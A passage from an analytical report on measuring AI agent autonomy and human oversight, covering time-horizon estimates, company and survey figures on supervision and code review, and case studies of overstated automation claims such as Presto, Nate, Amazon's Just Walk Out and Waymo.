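p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the agent fails half the time, which few people would accept from an agent running unattended. If h is five hours and b is set to 1 for illustration, the agent succeeds 80% of the time on 75-minute tasks, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about three minutes.

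The three-minute horizon shouldn't be taken literally. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Still, the horizon for reliable work is much shorter than the headline horizon.

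METR's figures have risen a good deal since the February study. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) cites a horizon of 16 hours and describes it as time for which Claude "could work". A footnote in the February study warned against this confusion between the time a task takes a person and the time a model can run. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Among recent models, horizons have doubled roughly every four months, compared with the seven months METR first reported in 2025. Models lag behind on work that requires judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations,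 and its staff considered none of them useful, although the newest models have moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year.

The growth trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the estimated lengths of those horizons. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a set of 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of those 31. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon estimated at 16 hours could be 7 or 37 hours.

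A better test of the overhang would use real work. OpenAI has published one, in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates how often agents complete its researchers' tasks without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results by the time a person would need:

| Human time for the task | Completed without intervention, March 2026 | October 2026 |
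|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These rates are improving quickly, but they are much lower than a 50% horizon of 16 hours would suggest. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents, so reluctance to let agents run is unlikely to explain the gap.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that for matching models, 80%-success horizons estimated on METR's scale are 33 times those OpenAI observed internally and 41 times Google's. For the strongest models on 1 September, the estimate is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. That implies that agents reach 80% reliability only on tasks of about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google.

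The size of that gap depends partly on Naam's method, which converts general benchmark scores into METR-style hours where METR has no direct measurement. Real tasks also involve background that only colleagues know, so an agent may need a person for information rather than skill. People also sometimes step in when the agent would have managed alone. All of these would make internal figures understate what agents can do, but they would have to be very strong to explain a factor of 33.

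Agents can probably handle more autonomy than they are given for some work. OpenAI estimated their success rate without help at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. There may well be room for more autonomy in monitoring, but an organisation that gave its agents the same freedom to write that code would mostly create repair work. An organisation can't tell from a general time horizon which case applies to its own tasks, but it can find out by letting agents finish a sample of them without help and having people judge the results.

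Usage data from later in 2026 suggest that how far an agent runs also depends on what the user knows. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026. Claude did more work per instruction when the user knew more about the subject. Some of the autonomy that looks unused may therefore be unavailable to users who can't specify the job well enough. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), a study of its coding agent Codex, describes agents operating independently for "minutes or hours", but that range is too wide to show whether the typical run has become longer.

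### What AI companies report about their own work

In the 400,000 sessions, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. This division helps explain why AI companies publish such different figures about their own engineering.

Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing covered in Infobae's October article *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*. But Anthropic estimated in a September post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude led only 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision. At Google DeepMind, AI wrote most of the production code, but humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's October article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself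 Yet*.

Each company counted something different, as the shipping fix makes clear.

| What the company counts | How the shipping fix would count |
|---|---|
| Who wrote the code (Anthropic's 90%) | As AI work, since the agent wrote every line |
| Whether a person had to steer or contribute (Google DeepMind's 88%) | As needing a person, since a developer decided about unpaid orders |
| Whether the agent finished without intervention (OpenAI's 46%) | As a failure to finish alone, for the same reason |
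| Who led the work (Anthropic's 26%) | Probably as led by the developer, who chose the task and its scope |

A single code change can thus count as 100% AI-written even when the other three measures show human involvement. Authorship is the weakest of the four as evidence of autonomy, because people may direct and review AI-written code to any extent. For example, The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* reports that AI generates three-quarters of Google's new code and that human developers then review it.

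The share of Anthropic's code that Claude writes has also stopped changing much. Anthropic had already put it above 90% in June, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. The share of work that Claude led, however, rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. The 26% figure is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which could be wrong in either direction. The true share is higher if they overestimated human involvement, as Claude did in the February study, and lower if they counted too much work as led by Claude.

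A high share of authorship also doesn't show how much less code people write. The filing also reports that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. If 10% of that were written by hand, each engineer would be typing over 4.5 times as much code per day as they contributed in 2024. They almost certainly aren't, so Claude's share is probably well above 90%, but the published figure would be true either way.

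The growth in volume is more informative about review. If the number of changes had multiplied by 45 and reviewing hours had stayed the same, an engineer who spent 45 minutes reading a change in 2024 would now have one minute for it. Reviewing hours have probably grown, since engineers increasingly direct and review, according to the filing, but they can't have grown 45-fold. Either people now read much of this code very quickly, or AI reviewers and automatic tests do most of the checking. The authorship figure doesn't show how much of the checking is done by people and how much is automated.

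Some of the companies' other claims concern speed, which is a separate matter from how much people are involved. In August Anthropic said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of its merged code but that its research was not yet moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In November METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up from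 AI in its own progress. All these results are compatible with people steering nearly every change, since a team can work twice as fast with a person involved in everything. Agents that run alone may also fail to speed up a team if they produce work nobody needs.

Of these figures, Google DeepMind's comes closest to measuring how many items pass without a person. It implies that about 12% of code changes needed nobody to steer or contribute. A person may still have read and approved some of those changes before they were merged, so the share with no human involvement may be lower.

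## How much supervision business deployments report

Few businesses outside programming publish records of what their agents do, so most evidence about supervision there comes from asking the people who build or buy the agents. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan et al., 2025) is the most detailed such study, based on interviews about 20 systems and a survey of practitioners. It reports that 68% of deployed agents take at most ten steps before a person has to intervene, 47% take fewer than five, and 74% depend primarily on human evaluation. In 16 of the 20 interview cases, the agent follows a workflow people laid out in advance.

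Companies probably supervised their agents closely in 2025, as these results suggest. But the numbers come from fewer systems than it seems, and some figures measure something other than supervision.

### Who answered

The survey drew 306 valid responses, of which 86 concerned systems in production or in a pilot. More respondents may have deployed agents, because nearly all the questions were optional and only 111 people said what stage their system had reached. Sixty of the 86 answered the question about steps, so the 68% represents about 41 systems. Only 31 answered the one about evaluation. Even if Pan and colleagues had sampled at random, the 68% would have a margin of error of about ±12 percentage points. The abstract on the ICLR conference's site puts the same percentages next to "306 practitioners", which makes the sample behind the 68% look about five times as large as it was.

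The sample wasn't random either. Pan and colleagues recruited participants through their own professional networks and at technical events about agents they attended in late May, early August and mid-October 2025. Participants who had worked on several systems described only one, either the one they knew best or the most developed. Companies that tried an agent and gave up are probably missing from the sample. Most participants who stated a role were engineers, who should know how many steps their agent can take but may know less about what, for example, a claims department does with the output.

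The interviews ended in November 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since. Some of the limits Pan and colleagues recorded must be looser by now, though a company may keep an old limit because nobody has revisited it.

### What a "step" measures

In the paper's terminology, tasks consist of subtasks, and subtasks consist of steps, the small actions that an agent takes by itself. The survey question was worded more loosely, as "how many steps or cycles can execute autonomously until user input is required", with answers ranging from "four or fewer" to no limit. One engineer might count every tool call, while another might count a whole round of planning, acting and checking as one cycle. The agent in the shipping example made four tool calls before asking about unpaid orders and four afterward, so it would belong in the lowest group if tool calls were counted.

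The more serious difficulty is that the "user" isn't always someone supervising the agent. About 40% of the deployed systems mainly serve customers outside the organisation. If a customer asks a help-desk agent where a parcel is, the agent looks up the order, replies, and waits for the next message. It has taken two steps before needing user input, and no employee has seen any of it. Another 7.5% of the systems mainly serve other software, so their "user" isn't a person. Conversely, an agent with no limit on its steps may spend an hour on a draft that an expert always reads before anyone relies on it.

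The 68% is therefore good evidence that most runs were short and much weaker evidence that an employee was supervising them. When Pan and colleagues included prototypes and research systems, longer runs became more common, which fits their view that companies tighten the limits before deploying agents. The increase would also fit a simpler explanation, that companies deploy agents on short jobs first.

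The 74% figure has a similar problem. It is the share of respondents who ticked at least one manual method when asked to select every method that gave them confidence in the quality of their system's output. The manual methods included expert review, but also "red teaming", in which people try to make the system fail, often before launch. The question didn't ask which method respondents relied on most, and ticking a manual method doesn't show that anyone checks the agent's daily work. About half of respondents (52%) used an AI model as a judge, and 39% combined one with human checking.

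### An insurance system, step by step

In one of the 20 cases, an agent automates work on insurance claims by following a predefined workflow. It looks up whether the policy covers the treatment, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and finally identifies risks. The agent does each step on its own but can't reorder the steps, skip one or choose a different one. A second model scores the confidence of each response. Human experts review the low-confidence responses and a random sample of the high-confidence ones.

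In the earlier formula, the low-confidence cases are the exceptions, *e*, and the random sample is the audit, *s*. Pan and colleagues give neither number, so the human labour could range from a light check to nearly full review. They also mention insurance authorisation agents that assist nurses, apparently meaning this system. The workflow diagram would look the same whether a nurse reads every recommendation before acting on it or sees only what the system flags. In the first case, a person sees every claim and the confidence score only determines which ones get a second look, while in the second, most claims may pass without anyone seeing them.

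The audit matters more here than it would for code. A coding agent can check within minutes whether its program compiles and passes the tests, but the insurance team learns of a mistake when money is lost or a patient's approval comes late. Until then, the random sample is the only part of the process likely to show that a confident answer is wrong. The team had no public data to test against and spent months collecting and labelling its own.

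Only one of the 20 systems explores freely. It migrates code for the data-processing tool Spark and works in a sandbox, a copy cut off from the live system. The code merges only after it passes software checks.

### Unreliable agents or busy reviewers

Pan and colleagues attribute the short runs mainly to concerns about reliability. Errors accumulate over a long run. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time and never notices its own mistakes would complete ten steps correctly 82% of the time, but fifty steps only 36% of the time. Real agents catch some of their mistakes, so the decline is usually slower, but several interviewed teams said that correctness failures increased as tasks became more complex. Of the 29 respondents who ranked their challenges, 38% put core technical performance, which includes reliability, first.

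Researchers at Princeton give some reason to expect this to last. They found that agents' calibration and safety had improved noticeably, but that consistency and discrimination (how well an agent's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones) had improved little. A judge model with the same weakness would undermine the insurance system's routing, because wrong claims would often score as high as right ones.

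Another explanation is that people can check only so much at once. An agent that stops after five steps leaves little to review, whereas one that stops after two hundred may leave an afternoon's reading. If so, even a fairly reliable agent would need short runs for as long as someone has to vouch for the result. Pan and colleagues' survey could hardly have detected this. Respondents asked what determined the number of steps could choose the complexity of the problem, unpredictable planning, preset limits or "I do not know", but not reviewers' capacity. The interviews added a third reason, unrelated to trust, which is the time users have to wait.

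Some deployments with long chains of work support the reviewer explanation. *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (Lorica, 2026) describes how DBS Bank uses chains of 70 to 80 specialised agents to help prepare credit memos, with people responsible for the final analysis. A credit officer can read a memo however many agents contributed to it, which would suggest that the size of the product limits autonomy more than the number of steps does. However, Lorica warns that most such results come from vendors or the companies themselves. The bank's staff may well also check the work at points along the chain.

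An experiment could test whether companies keep agent runs short because the agents are unreliable or because reviewers have too little attention to spare. A company could run the same tasks with a stop every five, twenty or fifty steps, and have experts with unlimited time grade all the results. If the experts found more errors after longer runs, the problem would be the agent's reliability. If they found about the same number, but the ordinary reviewers missed more of them or took much longer, the problem would be review. Ordinary business changes offer rougher evidence. If a company lengthens its runs after adopting a better model, with the same staff, it was probably worried about the agent. If it does so after hiring reviewers, with the same model, it was probably short of attention.

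Unreliability is the better-supported explanation for the systems of 2025, because the people who built them cited it. The case for a shortage of reviewers is stronger for coding in 2026, as the LeadDev survey below indicates.

### Permission to change live systems

VentureBeat, a technology news site, has surveyed companies about whether their agents may change live systems based on automated checks alone. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that in August 56% of organisations with autonomous agents either allowed some such changes or were building towards it within a year, down from 75% in July.

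Both percentages combine what companies do with what they plan to do. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) separates the two for June.

| Survey | Already allow some changes | Building towards it within a year | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| June, 157 enterprises | 34% | 33% | 66% |
| August, organisations with autonomous agents | 32% | 24% | 56% |
| August, all 140 respondents | 27% | 20% | 47% |

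June's percentages may include organisations without autonomous agents, so either August row could be the right comparison. Depending on the row, the share that already allowed unreviewed changes fell by two or seven points, and the share planning to allow them fell by nine or thirteen. Over the summer, companies seem to have become more hesitant to permit more, while withdrawing little of what they already permitted.

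Even this may read too much into the surveys, because each month's respondents were a separate, self-selected group of readers and panel members. July's sample had 108 enterprises, according to a news briefing by Renascence. Final purchasing decision-makers made up 44% of respondents in July and 53% in August. That shift should have raised the figure, because decision-makers were more permissive than other respondents in both months, so it doesn't explain the decline, though Plumb raises that possibility. With July's mix of respondents, August's 56% would have been about 55%. Among decision-makers alone, the share fell from 88% to 61%.

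Other differences between the samples are harder to rule out. The share of respondents using OpenAI's own evaluation tools went from 31% in July to 59% in August. Companies rarely adopt software that fast, so the August respondents probably came from different kinds of companies, in ways that the survey didn't record. The combined figure rose from 66% in June to 75%, then fell to 56%. That drop would be too large to attribute to chance in two random samples of this size, but these samples weren't random. Enthusiasm had probably stopped growing, but it would take another survey or two to confirm that it fell.

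One possible reason for caution is that automated checks often miss problems. In August, 61% of respondents whose organisations test agents before deployment said that at least one agent or AI feature had passed the tests and then caused a failure that customers saw. In the same survey, 42% of organisations with autonomous agents expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future, compared with 20% in July. The survey doesn't establish that such failures changed any organisation's plans.

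The threshold for "already allow" is also low because it includes permission limited to specific low-risk agents or changes. A company that lets an agent update version numbers without review counts the same as one that lets agents release nearly everything. Neither answer shows what share of changes goes through without human review.

Survey results can depend heavily on how the question is worded. Campus Technology's *Agentic AI Moves from Pilot Phase to Production* (2026) reports a survey by Caylent, a vendor, in which 98% of enterprise leaders would let agents change live systems autonomously under specific conditions. The safeguards they wanted included "approval gates", which may well require a person's approval. PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) reports that every wholesale firm, 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms in its survey limited agents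 to looking things up. Caylent's figure measures willingness under conditions respondents were free to imagine, while PYMNTS measured the access agents actually had.

A single survey answer can also combine supervised and unsupervised agents. In a July 2025 survey of 603 business and technology leaders, covered by Fortune (2025), 39% restricted agents to "supervised use cases or noncore processes". An agent on a noncore process may run unsupervised because the process is minor.

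### Agents that review agents' code

LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports that 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code that those agents wrote, and 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it merges. If both percentages describe the same respondents, at least 29% of them must have both kinds of review. That is well over half of those with agent reviewers, so in most of these organisations agents review code in addition to developers.

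The survey also supports the explanation that people can't review more. Half of respondents said that developers had been opening at least 25% more pull requests since adopting AI tools, and 67% said that pull requests had become larger. Forty-five percent said that review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in software delivery. More respondents said that review had slowed down (38%) than sped up (25%).

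CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review as a remedy for a shortage of human reviewers. This is a reason for caution about the 45%, but less so about the 82%, which does little to support replacing reviewers. CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that most of the company's own low-risk changes ship without human review. Engineers there who ship risky changes without requesting review lose the freedom to skip it until their record improves, so people still manage the system even when nobody reads a change.

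"Manually review" covers a wide range of effort. When asked about AI-generated code, 58% of respondents said they understood its intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked whether it ran and passed its tests. The 82% figure therefore shows that a person usually opens the change, but much less about how long they spend on it. A later section examines whether such review catches mistakes.

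### What developers disclose

Developers' documentation cannot fully replace surveys as a source on oversight. The latest AI Agent Index, for 2025, has 45 fields for each of its 30 agents, and its researchers found no public information for 200 of the 1,350 fields, or about 15%. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reports that the largest gaps include how developers monitor agents and how they evaluate risks, which an assessor of oversight would need to know.

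The gaps also tend to be larger where agents have more freedom. Browser agents, which click and fill in forms on websites, operate at Levels 4 and 5 of the five-level scale, where users have little chance to intervene during a task. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, 64% of the safety-related fields for browser agents are empty, compared with 63% for business agents and 43% for chat agents. Of the 13 agents with the highest autonomy, only four have a published safety evaluation of their behaviour: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

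A developer may monitor an agent closely and publish nothing about it, so an empty field doesn't mean that the safeguard is missing. The developer of a business agent can document which approval steps the product offers, but the customer decides which to switch on and who responds to them. Even if the developer disclosed everything, an assessor would still need to ask the customer about those choices.

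### Surveys beside usage records

Surveys can capture human work that usage records miss, such as a clerk signing refusal letters. Interviews can also reveal why a limit exists. But respondents report what they believe happens, or what the policy requires. An engineer may sincerely say that people review all AI-written code without knowing how many colleagues approve it unread.

The two kinds of evidence can also produce similar numbers for unrelated reasons. Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, reports from a survey that a human verifies 69% of the decisions made by AI agents. Anthropic found a similar figure, 73%, for tool calls, but neither figure confirms the other, because Dynatrace's covers checks on decisions and Anthropic's covers any human involvement in single actions.

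The largest difference is in what gets counted. If nine companies each handle 100 items a day and review them all, while a tenth handles 10,000 and reviews none, a survey would correctly find that 90% of companies review everything, and records of the items would correctly show that people review 8% of them. Real deployments vary at least this much in size. Among the 35 that reported their number of users to Pan and colleagues, 43% served hundreds of people and 26% served between tens of thousands and more than a million a day. The survey counted each deployment once, so most deployed agents could stop within ten steps even if the few that run longer do most of the work.

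## Checking a claim that a system is fully autonomous

Surveys and usage records describe many agents at once, but a buyer, an investor or a regulator usually has to judge one claim about one product, such as "the system completes 95% of orders without human intervention". Seven questions cover most of the ways in which a claim like that can mislead:

1. What is the item? It could be a whole order or ride, or only one step of it.
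2. Which items are in the denominator? A company may have left out the hard ones, the ones that failed for some other reason, or the sites where the system works badly.
3. What counts as an intervention? Typing in an order and answering a question are both human work, even if nobody "takes over".
4. Who handles the exceptions, and who employs them?
5. What period does the figure cover?
6. Who counted?
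7. What record would show that the claim is false?

The order of the questions matters because an assessor can't count interventions before settling what an item is, or name the record that would disprove a figure before knowing what the figure covers. An assessor with time for only one question should probably ask the fourth. In the next four cases, the people whose work was in dispute worked out of customers' sight, many of them in another country. A company that pays such people will have invoices or payroll records, even if its product pages never mention them.

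### Orders that someone else typed in

Presto Automation sold Presto Voice, a speech system that takes orders at drive-through restaurants. In five registration statements between October 2022 and May 2023, the company said the product eliminated "human order taking", and it told investors that its "non-intervention" rate was above 95%. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the facts behind both claims in *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025).

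| Question | What the SEC found |
|---|---|
| Item | One drive-through order |
| Denominator | The rates of 95% to 99% came from one large customer's restaurants, which used another company's technology |
| Intervention | Only an action by restaurant staff |
| Who handled the rest | Off-site workers, mainly in the Philippines and India, whom Presto hired, trained and supervised |
| Period | From September 2022, these workers entered every order that came through Presto's own technology; in a newer version, on trial from June 2023, they entered about 70% |
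| Who counted | For the other company's technology, that company, and Presto didn't verify its figures |
| Record that would show the claim false | Who entered each order |

In the original version of Presto's own technology, software turned the customer's words into text, a worker abroad read the text and entered the order, and software read the confirmation back to the customer. Presto counted only interventions by restaurant staff, so an order that a worker in Manila typed in still counted as "non-intervention". A restaurant could therefore have a 95% non-intervention rate even if workers abroad entered every order.

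People inside the company saw the problem. One executive complained in January 2023 that Presto was quoting its 95% figure to investors while "AI is doing NONE of the work". Even so, the company was still saying in August that the product took over 95% of orders "without any human intervention", according to Gizmodo's *The Secret Behind AI Drive-Thrus?*

Presto disclosed the human involvement in stages, after it learned of the investigation. In October 2023 it disclosed that it used off-site workers, and in November it said that over 70% of orders needed one. In December it explained that this figure covered only the few restaurants testing the newer version, and that most of its other restaurants needed a worker for every order. The November figure had therefore left out most of its restaurants. Presto also disclosed that its non-intervention rate averaged only 85% across the restaurants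 using its own technology. It settled the case without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

A later version, which Presto called "Pure AI", passes orders directly to restaurant staff when it can't complete them. If no off-site workers remain, the non-intervention rate would now account for everyone who handles an order, but it could also be lower. Suppose restaurant staff now have to step in on 20% of orders. The rate would have fallen from 95% to 80%, even though the share of orders that no person handles had risen from zero to 80%.

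### A test purchase that proved little

Nate was a shopping app marketed as able to buy anything from any online shop with one tap. Its founder, Albert Saniger, raised over $42 million, partly by describing the app as "able to transact online without human intervention". In April 2025 federal prosecutors and the SEC both charged Saniger with fraud. MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025) reports that he has pleaded not guilty, so the claims below about the company's conduct are allegations.

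According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2025), an employee of a venture fund asked for Nate's "failure rate today in terms of when a human needs to get involved". Saniger replied in February 2020 that success ranged from 93% to 97%, and exceeded 99% for the company's target audiences and most-used sites. But these figures covered "the automation piece only", excluded failed credit cards and out-of-stock items, and assumed "a user base that fairly represents the entire world". Nate had no such user base, so the rates were for hypothetical orders. The SEC alleges that contractors and other workers completed virtually all the actual orders by hand. The investor's question was nearly right, but a better one would have been how many of the previous month's orders a contractor had worked on.

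The same employee had also tried the app, and the purchase went through. This was weak evidence, because a successful purchase shows that the job got done and reveals nothing about who did it. The SEC alleges that Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations, and gave them a "VIP" list of investors' email addresses so that workers could complete those orders promptly. An investor would have learned more by placing orders unannounced, from an unfamiliar address, and timing them. Saniger had told another investor that the average order took 10 seconds, and a person would have needed much longer. (Timing isn't conclusive either, since an app can display a confirmation before the purchase has gone through.)

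In *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that Nate had an "automation rate dashboard", which could have shown the company's claim to be false, and that Saniger restricted access to it and told employees the data was a trade secret. The office also alleges that in June 2021, as the company closed its second round of fundraising, an employee told Saniger that the rate was "essentially zero". Companies do have legitimate secrets, but a buyer has good reason to doubt an advertised automation rate if the vendor refuses to show how it was calculated.

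The date of a claim matters too. From the autumn of 2021, Nate used bots, simple programs trained on particular websites, to complete a significant portion of its orders. The SEC objects that the bots are far less advanced than the AI Saniger had described. That difference matters to an investor who thought they were buying a stake in new technology, but it doesn't affect a measure of human involvement, which is no higher for an order completed by a crude script than for one completed by a neural network.

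According to *The First Real Test* (2026), by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, Saniger responded publicly after a news article in June 2022 cast doubt on the technology. He said that Nate relied on "humans-in-the-loop" only for payment risks, data labelling, training, and completing purchases in certain "edge cases". Many honest companies would describe their exceptions in the same way. The answer is uninformative without a number, because "edge cases" could mean 2% of orders or nearly all of them. In June 2026, Quinn Emanuel expected this to be the first case about false AI claims to go towards trial instead of settling. A status conference was set for 5 November.

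A false number isn't enough to prove the charges against Saniger, which allege that he knew the claims were untrue or recklessly disregarded whether they were. The provision on false statements that the SEC applied to Presto requires only negligence. An assessor usually can't find out what an executive knew, but can check whether any ordinary meaning of the words would make the figure true. If the allegations are right, no meaning of "human" or "order" makes Nate's 93% true, and whether that was fraud is for a court to decide. Presto's 95% could be true at some restaurants if "intervention" meant intervention by restaurant staff, but investors had no reason to guess that. That wording is misleading, and publishing the definition would fix it. Presto's claim to have eliminated human order taking was false, according to the SEC. Other claims are true in an ordinary sense but cover less than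 readers assume.

### Seven hundred reviews per thousand sales

Amazon's Just Walk Out system lets shoppers take goods and leave without stopping at a till. Cameras and shelf sensors track what each person takes, and the shopper gets a receipt. In 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that about 1,000 workers in India were checking purchases. *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores* gives the figure at the centre of the dispute as about 700 human reviews per 1,000 sales in mid-2022, against a target of 20 to 50.

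Amazon (2024) called it "untrue" that its checkout technology relies on human reviewers watching from afar. It said its employees label shopping data to improve the models and "don't watch live video of shoppers to generate receipts". But Outsource Accelerator's *Amazon's checkout system relies on Indian workers for human review* reports that the company also told reporters employees may validate "a small minority" of visits when the system can't determine with complete confidence what someone bought.

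A rate of 700 reviews per 1,000 sales could be consistent with reviews in only a small minority of visits, because one visit can involve several reviews. If employees checked an average of three uncertain moments in each visit they reviewed, 700 reviews would affect only about 233 of the 1,000 sales. Outsource Accelerator restates the figure as workers verifying "up to 700 out of every 1,000" sales, but that is the most the figure allows, and the actual number may have been lower. Some reviews may also have served only to label training data, without affecting anyone's receipt. The figure was nearly two years old when Amazon replied, so the system may have improved by then.

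Amazon's denial that employees watch live video doesn't rule out their checking a recording before the shopper gets a receipt, and validating an uncertain visit seems to involve something like that. "A small minority" of visits could mean 2% or 30%. To settle the matter, Amazon would have to publish the number of visits in a given month and the number in which a person checked or changed the receipt.

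Even by Amazon's own account, people help run Just Walk Out. In the earlier formula, the labelling is part of F, the fixed upkeep, and the uncertain visits are exceptions. The reported target suggests that Amazon never expected the exceptions to reach zero. Amazon could accurately claim that shoppers don't wait for a cashier, but not that nobody looks at what they bought.

### Advice to a driverless car

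Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, words its claim more carefully. When a Waymo robotaxi is unsure what to do, it can ask a remote assistant, but Waymo says the assistants give advice and the car does the driving. The arrangement drew attention in February 2026, when Waymo's safety chief told a Senate hearing that some of the assistants work in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

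Senator Edward Markey asked seven self-driving companies about their remote workers. Waymo answered that its staff had never driven a car remotely on American roads. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) describes the closest thing to an exception, in which some American staff can prompt a stopped car to creep out of a traffic lane at 2 mph. Waymo said it had used this only in training. Tesla told the senator that its remote workers occasionally pilot cars at up to 10 mph (TechYes, 2026). A claim that no human drives would therefore be accurate for Waymo, by its own account, but not for Tesla.

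Waymo also published enough to estimate the labour involved. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that about 70 assistants are on duty at any time, for 3,000 vehicles that provide over 400,000 rides a week. Hawkins, The Verge's transportation editor, adds that half of the assistants are in the United States and half in the Philippines. Seventy people on duty around the clock amount to 11,760 hours of work a week, or about 1.8 minutes per ride. The cars cover roughly ten miles per ride, which would take a human driver far longer, so the assistants can't be doing a large share of the driving.

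However, 70 assistants could be handling very different numbers of requests, so the staffing figure doesn't show how many rides pass without help. If the assistants were busy for a tenth of their shifts and each request took a minute, they would handle about 70,000 requests a week, or fewer than one for every five rides. If they were busy half the time and each request took 30 seconds, they would handle about 700,000, or nearly two per ride.

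The number of requests for remote help is not public. TechYes reports that Markey criticised the refusal to disclose how often remote workers intervene, and the Office of Senator Edward Markey (2026) accused the industry of a "stunning lack of transparency" in a March report. The criticism is fair, since Waymo presumably logs every request. The company could publish the share of rides with at least one request and the share in which the car could not have continued without an answer.

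By the definition used here, answering a query from a car is an intervention, so a ride with even one answered query involved a person. Waymo's claim is true of the driving and may or may not be true of the ride. The narrower claim is fair, and it matters most to safety regulators deciding who is in control of the vehicle, but it isn't evidence that robotaxis run without people. The count of 70 assistants also leaves out other people who keep the fleet running, such as those who clean the cars and fetch the ones that break down.

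### Customers who leave without a word

Most organisations will face these questions in customer service, where vendors advertise a resolution rate, the share of conversations that an AI agent resolves without passing them to an employee. The rate depends on what the software counts as resolved, because many customers stop replying without saying whether their problem was solved.

Intercom, which sells a customer-service agent called Fin, has published a definition of Fin's resolution rate. A resolution is "confirmed" if the customer indicates that Fin's last answer was satisfactory, and "assumed" if the customer leaves after that answer without asking for more help. The rate is the number of resolutions of both types divided by the number of conversations in which Fin took part.

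A hypothetical shop gets 1,000 enquiries in a week. It sends 200 sensitive ones, such as suspected fraud, straight to its staff, and the agent answers the other 800. Of those 800 customers, 240 confirm that the answer helped, 320 leave without saying whether it did, and 240 ask for an employee and get one. The shop then follows up with the 320 and finds that 190 had what they needed, 80 phoned within a week to ask an employee the same thing, and 50 gave up.

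| What the shop could report | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution rate, silent customers included | (240 + 320) / 800 | 70% |
| Confirmed resolutions only | 240 / 800 | 30% |
| Resolutions as a share of all enquiries | (240 + 320) / 1,000 | 56% |
| Enquiries that no employee handled within a week | (240 + 190 + 50) / 1,000 | 48% |
| Enquiries solved without an employee | (240 + 190) / 1,000 | 43% |

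Counting silent customers as satisfied raises the rate from 30% to 70%. The 30% figure is too low, though, because many satisfied customers never reply, including 190 of the 320 here. The shop could estimate the rate more accurately by contacting a random sample of silent customers and applying the result to the rest. It should also match conversations with later phone calls and emails from the same people, which requires no survey, and the call log would show that 70% is too high.

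The 70% rate can also rise without the shop solving any more problems. If the shop hides the button for reaching an employee, and 60 of the 240 people who would have pressed it give up instead, those 60 conversations count as assumed resolutions and the rate rises to 78%. The shop's labour figures also improve, because its staff have fewer conversations to handle.

The 48% includes the 50 customers who gave up, because no employee handled their enquiries. A measure of human involvement can't distinguish work that an agent finished from work that nobody did, so a buyer needs the 43% as well. Buyers who pay per resolution, as Intercom's customers have done, have a direct reason to calculate it, because they pay for an assumed resolution whether or not the customer got an answer.

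### Ten thousand agents and the people who directed them

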